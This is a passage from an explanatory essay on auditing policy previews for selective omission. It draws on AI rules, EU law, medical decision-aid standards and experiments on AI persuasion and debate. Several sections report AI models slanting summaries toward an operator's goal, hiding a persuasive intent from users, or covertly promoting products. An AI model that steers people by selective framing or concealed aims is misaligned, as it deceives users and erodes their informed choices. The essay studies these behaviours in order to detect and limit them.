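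Later endorsement should carry some weight, because people also change their values for good reasons. Someone who had never thought about low-income drivers might start to care about them after seeing a preview of a congestion charge. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves the student's critical self-reflection. The student's later approval seems to count for something, though honest persuasion would still have been better.

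One way to strengthen the test would be to have people approve the rules for selecting scenarios before anyone knew which side those rules would help. Another would be to have them give their verdict only after they had also seen an opponent's selection. Neither method reveals values that no preview has influenced, but both make it harder for a selector to create the approval that the test checks for.

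An AI system could weaken the test further by predicting that viewers would approve and treating that prediction as permission. OpenAI's current Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, rules this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but forbids it to act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it expects.

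### What the EU prohibits

Sunstein, who proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, argues that a law needs only an approximate definition of manipulation, as long as the definition picks out the practices that governments should regulate.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

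An accurate but lopsided preview could count as a deceptive technique. The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, treat misleading information as deceptive even when it isn't false, and a chart can mislead without containing a false number. Whoever selects the preview doesn't have to intend harm, because the ban covers techniques whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour. Under the guidelines, it can even cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The campaigner probably falls outside the ban, since the guidelines distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

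The condition about harm is a bigger obstacle. The Act mainly covers serious damage to people's health or finances. If an insurer's preview leaves out the years in which a plan pays out badly, a family that trusts the preview could lose thousands of euros. If a ministry's preview leaves out an economic shock, the harm is harder to trace, because each viewer casts one vote among millions, parliament may amend the policy, and the shock may never happen. A regulator would have to link the preview to the result of the vote, and that result to significant harm. Article 5 therefore applies more easily to previews of private choices than to previews of public ones, even though a misleading preview of a public choice can affect far more people.

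The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the ban may not cover a traditional tax calculator, even though it covers a language model that summarises the calculator's results.

Separately, the Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour as high-risk. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but not a ban. A ministry could argue that its preview was intended only to inform voters.

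### What OpenAI tells its models

AI companies' own rules can apply even when nobody can prove significant harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Two of the spec's five core values bear on previews. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and human agency requires it to help people understand their options and make their own decisions. A preview that hid the shock would fail the human agency requirement, though it would satisfy a narrow reading of the honesty requirement because every figure in it would be true.

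Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt with emphasis more directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said one aim was not to steer users with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that the same version barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. It also barred developers, the companies and organisations that build products on OpenAI's models, from presenting a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda.

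In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defined "lying by omission" as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This describes the hider almost exactly, but not the template user, who withholds nothing deliberately. The same version told models to account for the possible side effects of their advice. If there were many, the model should summarise the key points and offer a more detailed audit trail on request, which would be a good format for a preview.

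However, the rule against lying was only a default that a developer or user could override with an explicit instruction. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. The model does so, although the user may not know about the instruction. Readers of that answer can at least see which side it takes, unlike viewers of a chart with no shock scenario.

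A ministry that explicitly told a model to leave out the shock could therefore get around the default. It might still break OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid some kinds of intentional deception, or one of the Spec's red lines. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people at scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found that the October 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

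Whether a one-sided chart crosses the red line depends on what counts as manipulation, so the philosophical disagreement applies here too. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a legitimate government asking for a preview of its own policy that is accurate but missing one scenario.

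### What Anthropic tells its models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It states that Claude should not intentionally create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists non-deception and non-manipulation as separate parts of the constitution's idea of honesty.

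The constitution allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, so Claude could help the film-maker if a shock was likely enough to deserve the attention. The constitution also contains a version of the disclosure test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

The ban on false impressions applies to an accurate but lopsided preview more directly than Article 5 does, because it requires no proof of harm. But it covers only intentional false impressions. If an omission comes from a template, a weaker duty to share relevant information applies, and an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh that duty.

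Under the constitution, Claude isn't being dishonest when it argues for one side at a campaigner's request, because the campaigner knows what they asked for. But when a ministry requests a one-sided preview and then shows it to the public, the readers didn't ask for it and may not know it is one-sided. A clear label would solve this, but the ministry could remove the label afterward.

Anthropic acknowledges on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Rules like these don't guarantee neutral summaries. In the JANUS experiment, models including OpenAI's shifted their wording towards an institution's goal.

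Both companies' rules also depend on what information the model has. If a ministry's analysts run three scenarios and give a model only two of them to summarise, the model can follow every rule on honesty and still produce the hider's preview. The model might ask whether there were other runs, but it would have to rely on the ministry's answer, which only someone with access to the ministry's records could check.

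## Auditing a preview for what it leaves out

The hider deletes an embarrassing simulation and the template user never runs it, but they publish the same chart. An auditor who wants to tell them apart needs the selector's records:

- The full list of runs, including abandoned ones, with the settings and results of each. The hider's list contains a shock and the template user's doesn't.
- The rule for choosing which results to show, and the date the selector adopted it. A rule that drops anything less than 10 percent likely is more suspicious if it appeared after the results did.
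- The prompts and objectives for any AI model that drafted scenarios or wrote the summary.
- The metrics that the selector considered and dropped. Someone who calculated how many households would lose out, then reported only average income, should have to say why.

Studying the display more closely is a poor substitute for these records. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell from a clip of at most 12 seconds how a speaker was handling information. The clips came from films and from party games in which players hide their roles. One model, Qwen3-Omni, caught 47 percent of the cases in which a speaker held something back, but about three quarters of the cases it flagged were false alarms. After training on the benchmark's own clips, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 16 percent. Two people who could consult the whole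 story agreed with the benchmark's labels 86 percent of the time. Studying a chart on its own probably has the same limits, since nothing in the hider's chart points to a shock.

### A register of planned runs

A register makes the selector commit to a plan before seeing any results:

1. The selector files the options, baseline, scenarios, metrics and selection rule with an outside body.
2. The simulation software logs every run automatically, with its settings and result.
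3. The selector publishes the preview and explains any departure from the plan.
4. The auditor compares the plan, the log and the preview, and asks about every planned run that is missing and every unplanned run that appears.

A complete log also lets an honest selector prove that nothing is hidden, which would be valuable, judging by Dai and colleagues' model.

Most of the clinical trials that US law required to post results on a public registry missed the one-year deadline. Published trials can be hard to check too. Reviewers for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, examined 209 trials for *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). In 100 of them, the write-ups gave too little detail to show whether the researchers had reported their outcomes selectively.

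A register of simulations would be easier to evade, because a selector could run a thousand simulations privately and register only the flattering ones. An auditor could partly prevent this by setting some of the assumptions, such as the depth of a recession, after the selector has filed the plan. The selector could still run simulations beforehand, but couldn't be sure which would match the official one.

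### Random reselection from the same pool

An auditor who has the full list of runs can check how unusual the published selection is. Software draws many other selections of the same size from that list, builds a preview from each, and counts how often the preferred option changes. Walgrave and colleagues used this method on the Belgian voting questionnaire.

The invented example of policies A and B has only three scenarios, which make three possible pairs, and A comes out ahead in one of them. Three pairs are too few to show much, because a selector choosing a pair at random would favour A a third of the time.

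Now suppose the analysts ran 30 scenarios, with ten booms, ten steady economies and ten shocks, and that each type gave the same results as before. The published preview averages six of them and includes no shock. There are 593,775 ways to choose six scenarios from 30, and they give these results:

| Policy with higher average income | Policy with fewer households worse off | Share of selections |
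|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6.5% |
| A | B | 36.8% |
| Tie | B | 15.3% |
| B | B | 41.3% |

Only about one selection in 15 therefore puts A ahead on both metrics. The selector should have to justify such an unusual choice, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended to mislead. The table also shows that neither policy reliably leads on income, while B almost always leaves fewer households worse off. Viewers could learn more from those two facts than from any single selection of six.

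These percentages treat every scenario as equally likely. If economists have a credible estimate of the risk of a shock, the auditor should draw shocks at that rate.

A selector can also defeat the method by filling the pool with favourable scenarios. If only two of the 30 scenarios were shocks, 63 percent of selections would contain no shock, so a published preview without one would look ordinary.

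When a preview uses simulated citizens, the auditor should vary the model's settings as well as the scenarios. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of a well-known study that used a language model to imitate survey respondents. The correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the settings. A selector who tried several settings and kept one could therefore get very different answers from the simulated citizens without changing the scenarios.

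### Paired prompts

To find out whether an operator's goal affected a summary, an auditor can repeat the JANUS experiment on the real system:

1. Obtain the exact instructions that the model received.
2. Make a second copy without the operator's goal, and leave everything else the same.
3. Give the model the same simulation results under each set of instructions, many times.
4. Compare which results it includes, what comes first and how it words them.

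The auditor can also swap the names of the two policies, so that each appears with the other's results. If the model's treatment depends only on the results, each set of results should get the same praise and caveats as before.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) used a related comparison to measure political bias. The paper describes 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, selection of information, includes cherry-picking facts and dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits. Another covers framing and emphasis, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph. An auditor could use the list when comparing summaries.

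The researchers chose 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to present both topics as good, bad, right and wrong, in five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is how similarly the tested model treats the two topics in its rhetoric and framing. Helpfulness consistency is how directly it answers each request.

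A model needs to do well on both even-handedness and helpfulness. It can look even-handed by hedging every answer, but then its answers may not be useful. Adopting whatever slant the user requests can make it look helpful even when it is misleading.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and another with a right-wing slant. The training gave the highest reward to helpful answers that fell midway between the two. The other half were one-sided requests, and the training rewarded direct, substantive answers to them.

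| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had the highest average score under all four AI judges the researchers tried, although its sentiment score was only 45.2 percent under the strictest judge. Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment score rose to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness score fell to 52.4 percent.

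So developers can reduce lopsided treatment without making a model evasive. But balance in this training means the midpoint between two slanted answers from another model, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any asymmetry in those answers would carry over. Their topics are also mostly American. The bigger limitation for previews is that consistent treatment can still be incomplete. For example, a model could treat both sides alike while ignoring the health effects of every policy.

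### Coverage checks

A coverage check looks for affected groups and outcomes that a preview leaves out. The auditor starts with a list of these that someone other than the selector drew up, preferably before the simulations began. For each item, the auditor records whether the preview gives a figure, mentions the item without a figure, or omits it. The selector can then explain the gaps, since some omissions are reasonable. The auditor publishes the completed list with those explanations.

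Medical researchers have done this for a single item in patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos and websites that help people choose between treatments or decide whether to have a test. Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar (2021), in *What happens if I do nothing?*, checked whether 471 of these aids included the option of not actively intervening, which is close to the "no change" baseline in a preview. Two people assessed each aid independently, and the researchers discussed whether any omission was appropriate.

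They found that 270 aids included the option. Of the 201 that didn't, only 15 should have, because many covered decisions for which doing nothing made no sense, such as how to deliver a baby. Missing numbers were a much more common problem. Among the aids that included the option, 99 gave figures for what would happen, and another 77 could have but didn't. Checking only whether the option appeared would have missed most of the gaps.

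### A precedent in medicine

Decision aids also have international standards, so they are a useful precedent for auditing previews. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, explain that researchers knew by 2003 that the aids could change which treatments people chose. For example, fewer women had hysterectomies when they knew about non-surgical alternatives. There was also concern that, without standards, developers could use the aids to present biased information.

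More than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers from 14 countries helped choose the original criteria. The first checklist had 74 items, too many to use easily, so a later group of 127 people voted on which omissions would risk harmful bias. The result was six criteria that define a decision aid, six for certifying one, and four more for aids about screening.

*Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* lists several of these criteria. A decision aid must describe the options and the good and bad features of each. To be certified, it must also show the good and bad features in equal detail, with similar fonts, order and statistics. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* applies further quality criteria to individual aids, including whether they compare the options over the same period and out of the same number of people.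 These rules would suit a preview with little change.

Washington State began certifying aids under these criteria in 2016, and gives clinicians who use certified aids extra legal protection. Norway's health department uses the criteria to review aids for its national website. This gives developers a reason to have their aids checked, but a ministry publishing its own previews may have no such reason.

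Many decision aids omit important information. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* found that none of nine aids about a stroke treatment met the criterion for explaining how its developers would keep it up to date. In *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, fewer than a quarter of the aids disclosed whether their authors stood to gain or lose from people's choices, which is the first thing an auditor of previews would want to know.

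### Whether the standards improve choices

Decision aids help patients. In the Cochrane review, people who used them scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks and 75 percent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the evidence on values was less certain.

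Those trials compared aids with usual care, so they didn't measure how much the standards contributed. *Addressing Health Literacy in Patient Decision Aids* (2021) comes closer to testing a design rule. Knowledge improved more in studies of aids whose developers had tried to make them less mentally demanding, but those aids may also have been better in other ways.

The effect of decision aids on what people choose varies. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* found that they improved knowledge but had no statistically significant effect on whether people went for screening. An aid is meant to help people choose well rather than to get a target number to accept screening, so this result isn't necessarily a failure.

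Balance is harder to measure than knowledge. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, found ten studies that had assessed balance with at least ten people, and all ten relied on users' ratings. The share of users who called an aid completely balanced ranged from 16 to 96 percent. Aids that put the options side by side did best, at 70 percent or more, but Abhyankar and colleagues point out that the contents of a side-by-side table can still be unbalanced.

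Viewers' ratings are a poor way to audit a preview for what it leaves out, as a small experiment shows. Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008), in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option*, showed 106 people one of two versions of a video about colon cancer screening. Only one version included clips of two men explaining their decisions, one for screening and one against. People rated the version without the clips as clearer and better overall, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.5, even though they thought it leaned slightly more towards screening. Interest in being screened didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers didn't assign people at random, and most participants were already up to date with screening, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on people who are still undecided.

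If people find a preview easier to follow without the opposing case, a selector who tested two versions on the public might drop that case for that reason alone. Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, recommend testing new features experimentally for the biases they cause, as well as asking patients and experts with different perspectives.

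### Whose list, and what nobody imagined

Critics can object that an audit only moves the selector's power to whoever writes the checklist. If the checklist leaves out the environment, every preview that ignores it will pass. Everyone who voted on the minimum standards for decision aids had some experience with such aids, so they may have shared some blind spots.

This is a good reason to publish the list and let outsiders propose additions, but a flawed list is still better than none. People who write a list before a particular policy exists can't easily tailor it to that policy, and critics can argue about one public list more easily than about hundreds of separate omissions. Applying the same list to every preview also reveals patterns. Hoffmann and colleagues could count how often decision aids lacked figures for the option of doing nothing only because they checked every aid for them.

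An audit also can't count scenarios that nobody imagined. The register records only what the selector planned or ran, reselection draws from the existing pool, and paired prompts use results the model already has. A coverage check may catch an outcome the selector forgot, but not if the people who wrote the list forgot it too. The auditor should therefore say which outcomes the audit covered instead of declaring the preview complete.

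### Whether disclosure protects viewers

Even a perfect audit might make little difference if viewers ignored its findings. Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that whether people ignore such findings depends on what is disclosed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

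| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions roughly halved the effect. This supports giving auditors access to a model's prompts and objectives, and publishing them where viewers will see them. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may pay less attention to such notices as they get used to them.

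A less specific warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent on average. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

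This seems to conflict with the fault-tree experiment, in which a general warning did little to help students. The chatbot warning may have given people a reason to suspect someone's motives, while the students had no reason to think that anyone was trying to persuade them. The tasks also differed, since resisting an argument is easier than estimating how much a missing item matters. A preview requires viewers to do both.

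Disclosure after the fact may come too late. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped with the help of an AI that promoted certain products. When they later learned about the persuasion, most stood by their choices, with a drop of only about 5 percentage points. The drop was the same among people who had seen explicit warnings and labels throughout. Only about 35 percent of people noticed the bias with those warnings, compared with 18 percent without them and under 10 percent when the model had instructions to hide its intent. An audit published after a referendum might therefore change few minds, even among voters who read it.

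None of these experiments tested the most direct remedy, which is to add the missing result to the display. Viewers who see a warning know to be suspicious but not how far to revise their views, and they could also come to distrust a preview that is accurate and complete. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether people became better at telling balanced from slanted information. If an auditor finds a deleted shock, showing its results next to the others would give viewers evidence to reason with.

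An audit can also influence selectors before any viewer sees the preview. People who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. If a ministry expected an auditor to publish its prompts, it would have a reason to write prompts it could defend. That works only if the ministry can't choose what to hand over. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

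## Rival scenarios from opposing sides

In adversarial scenario generation, a person, organisation or AI system that opposes the favoured option searches for plausible scenarios and metrics under which that option looks worst. Opponents have a motive to think of scenarios that nobody ran, which an auditor who can check the selector's runs does not particularly have. The public sees the results next to the original preview, so viewers don't have to think of the missing outcomes themselves. When managers tried to extend a fault tree by thinking of what it left out, they only partly corrected their errors.

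### One round on policies A and B

Suppose a ministry favours policy A from the earlier invented example and publishes only the boom and steady scenarios, which on average put A ahead on both metrics. Its opponent adds a downturn to the steady scenario and gradually deepens it until it matches the full shock. If the results change in proportion to the depth, average income changes by 3 − 7*d* percent under A and 2 − 2*d* percent under B, where *d* runs from 0 (steady) to 1 (shock). The two are equal when *d* is 0.2, so a downturn only a fifth as deep as the shock eliminates A's lead on income. The opponent submits the scenario with that smaller downturn and the full shock.

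| Chosen by | Scenario | A: income | A: worse off | B: income | B: worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Boom | +6% | 10% | +3% | 15% |
| Ministry | Steady | +3% | 20% | +2% | 18% |
| Opponent | Mild downturn | +1.6% | 25% | +1.6% | 18.8% |
| Opponent | Shock | −4% | 45% | 0% | 22% |

The mild downturn is probably the more useful of the opponent's two scenarios. The ministry could dismiss the shock as alarmist, but it would struggle to dismiss a downturn a fifth as deep. An opponent who looked only for the worst case would have missed the milder one, so the instructions should also include a search for the smallest change that removes the favoured option's lead.

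The opponent can also add a metric, such as the average loss among households that end up worse off. The ministry can then reply, perhaps by simulating the recovery after the shock, in case A makes up its losses, or by arguing that one of the opponent's assumptions is impossible. Finally, the public sees both sets of scenarios on one screen, with labels showing who chose what.

### When competition brings out the truth

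In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision-maker who is well informed and knows what each party wants may not need competition, because they can draw the right conclusion from a party's silence. Competition can help a less informed or less alert decision-maker, but it isn't generally enough.

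Rival scenarios work best when the parties presenting them have strongly opposed interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Suppose the public is about to choose A but would choose B if it knew everything. B's supporters then gain by proving the missing facts, and A's supporters do the same when the public is about to choose B by mistake. Viewers can take each side's evidence at face value and still end up with the facts they need, which they could not do with a single selector.

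Competition can also weaken the power to design evidence. In the earlier courtroom model, the prosecutor got the judge to convict 60 defendants, only 30 of whom were guilty. If the defence then orders a further test that proves the guilt of just one of them, 59 defendants remain, of whom 29 are guilty. Each one's chance of guilt is now just below one half, so the judge acquits all 59.

The prosecutor can answer with a test that clears one innocent defendant, which leaves 29 guilty people out of 58 and restores the convictions. As long as the judge is unsure about any defendant, one side can gain by adding evidence. The process is stable only when the judge knows who is guilty, convicts those 30 defendants and acquits the other 70.

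This example assumes that each side can order any test. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) makes a similar assumption and finds that more competition tends to reveal more information. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on what evidence each sender can produce. If each sender alone can add any further information to what the others reveal, the receiver never learns less from competing senders than from colluding ones. An opponent who can't run the ministry's simulator, or can change only a few of its settings, doesn't meet that condition.

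Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two rivals who revealed information in turn. The single sender used noisy evidence, much as the prosecutor does. The two rivals revealed more in total, and the one who went first relied less on noisy evidence than the single sender had.

### When rivals leave the same gap

When opposing sides use the same model, their scenarios all leave out whatever the model leaves out. For example, Dutch parties that wanted to spend more on education couldn't use CPB's 2021 costings to show the returns on that spending, because CPB did all the calculations and its models didn't include those returns.

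AI opponents could have the same problem. Two copies of one language model may take opposite sides on incomes and both leave out river pollution. Using models from different companies would probably help, but not always. In the futures wheel study, all three models compared listed almost no environmental consequences.

Opposing sides that use the same data can repeat the same errors. If both use a household survey that misses people without a fixed address, they may agree on a wrong figure, and viewers may trust it more because the opponents agree.

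Rivals can also share an interest in staying silent. Suppose policies A and B would both raise rents by the same amount. Neither side gains by reporting this, so the scenario fails to meet the condition that someone always wants the truth known. A third side arguing for no change would have a reason to bring up rents. A preview with only two sides will therefore tend to miss the faults its options share, and those faults matter most to anyone who would reject both.

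### What people do with two opposing frames

Political scientists have tested how people respond when they hear both sides, though they used short arguments instead of simulations. Park (2010), in *Competing Issue Frames and Attitude Consistency*, describes a 2004 study by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on government spending to help poor people. One frame emphasised giving them a chance to get ahead, and the other emphasised higher taxes. People who heard only one frame tended to move towards it. When people heard both, the framing effect disappeared, and their answers followed their general political principles.

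That is encouraging, but Sniderman and Theriault deliberately chose an issue that was important, longstanding and already contested. Most people had probably heard both arguments many times and already had a view. Few people have decided how many more households they would accept losing out in exchange for another point of average income. Opposing previews might cancel out on that question too, but it is less clear what people would then base their answers on.

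Park's own analysis of the 2004 US presidential election gives somewhat more reason for hope about people without firm views. Among people exposed to competing frames, political principles were more closely connected to the differences they saw between the candidates, especially if they held those principles weakly. But Park measured exposure partly by how competitive the election was in each state, and voters in competitive states may differ in other ways.

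In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when one side has a better argument. Their main example was a proposal to limit urban growth. They used four frames, two of which people in a preliminary test had found strong and two weak:

| | For limiting growth | Against limiting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Preserving open space | Economic costs, such as dearer housing |
| Weak | Building stronger communities | Voters lack the knowledge to decide |

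Chong and Druckman randomly gave people different combinations of these frames. When people saw both strong frames, the two largely cancelled out. When they saw a strong frame and a weak one, the strong frame still moved opinion, even if they read the weak one twice. In some cases the weak frame pushed people away from the position it supported.

In this experiment, a strong frame is one that people find persuasive, which may not be the one that matters most. If option A's main drawback takes several steps to explain and option B's is obvious, showing people both drawbacks could still leave them with a lopsided view.

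The timing of rival previews also matters. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran an experiment in which people were shown competing arguments about health care reform over several weeks. When people could choose what to read, they tended to keep the view they had formed after the first argument and reject later arguments. A rival preview that appears a month after the ministry's could therefore have little effect, even if it is better. The ministry should have to wait until the opponent's preview is ready before publishing its own.

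### AI systems that argue opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Most experiments with debate have used questions with known answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests, with 507 participants. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each in three turns of at most 100 words. In another condition, a single copy argued for one answer and took questions.

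| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One-sided adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant. The comparison with the one-sided adviser is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two groups started at different levels. The groups also had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between them afterwards could be due to chance.

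Combining several people's verdicts helped. When the researchers pooled individual answers and gave more weight to confident people, groups were right 65 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 46 percent before. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. In panels of copies of one model, judges with a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges with an incorrect one. In panels of different models, the opposite was true. A ministry would take a considerable risk if it let one model decide which rival scenarios to show.

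Debate about a fact has a built-in advantage because one side has to defend something false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this kind of debate by having two copies of GPT-4o argue before human judges over whether a claim was true. In a choice between higher average income and fewer losing households, both sides can be telling the truth, and then a judge's ability to spot lies doesn't help. These experiments support using rivals to check a forecast, such as how many households would lose out, but they provide little evidence about how people would then weigh those losses against higher average income.

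*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closer to value choices because it used 145 scenarios with subjective questions. Models argued more persuasively for positions they had favoured beforehand, and the second speaker had an advantage. If the model that argues both sides of a preview favours one side, the other may get a weaker advocate, even when both have equal space. Repeating the exchange with different models and the speaking order reversed would help to reveal this imbalance.

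The judge in that experiment was a language model, as was the main judge in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which tested an AI system in the style of American competitive policy debate. The system won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people, and the judge often praised the quality and density of its evidence. Policy debates involve values, but a win in this format measures skill at arguing, and a model's verdict can't show whether citizens would change their priorities. A direct test of previews would have people view rival simulations and then say how much of one outcome they would give up for another.

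### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Policy analysts already have a method for finding unfavourable scenarios systematically. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, set out what became known as robust decision making. Conventional analysis predicts the future and then looks for the best plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures that would break it:

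1. Analysts and the people making the decision agree on the options, the uncertainties and what counts as failure.
2. A computer simulates each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Software searches the results for a few conditions that most of the failures have in common.
4. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions, or show what it would cost to do so, and run the test again.

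RAND researchers applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became drier, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Knowing this combination is more useful to a water manager than having a thousand separate charts, and it suggests what to monitor.

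The method often compares options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best alternative. In the invented example, A's largest regret on income is 4 points, in the shock, and B's is 3 points, in the boom. For households worse off, A's largest regret is 23 points and B's is 5. People who want to avoid the largest regrets would choose B on both metrics, without having to agree on how likely a shock is. People willing to gamble could reasonably disagree.

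Robust decision making makes the search more thorough, but someone still sets the range of each uncertainty and decides what counts as failure. Policy B never fails in the three original scenarios if failure means that average income falls, but it fails in two of them if failure means that more than a sixth of households end up worse off. An opponent should therefore be able to set a different threshold and rerun the search, instead of only commenting on the results.

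### False balance

Giving each side equal space can make an unlikely scenario seem as likely as its rival. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of a sample of articles on global warming in leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. The journalists were following a norm of fairness, but their coverage made scientists seem much more divided than they were.

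The same could happen with the table of rival scenarios above. Suppose the full shock is the only real risk and has a 2 percent chance, with boom and steady conditions equally likely otherwise. Policy A then gives higher expected income (4.3 percent compared with 2.5 percent) and leaves slightly fewer households worse off (15.6 percent compared with 16.6 percent). Yet half the rows show a downturn, and people tend to spread probability evenly over the possibilities listed.

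Printing the probabilities may not be enough to solve the problem. In an experiment Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers.

So the design has to limit which scenarios reach the screen. The two sides should agree on a standard of plausibility before either searches, and someone without a stake in the result should estimate the probabilities. The opponent should also report how hard the search was, so that viewers know whether A loses its lead in 4 of 10,000 futures or in 4,000. If the opponent finds nothing plausible, that part of the screen should stay empty, with a note explaining why.

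A strict standard can exclude a disaster that is unlikely but severe. A 2 percent chance of a dam collapsing deserves space, even though a 2 percent chance of losing a week's income may not. The standard should therefore depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Setting it is a decision about values that the two sides may not be able to settle alone.

### Overload and vividness

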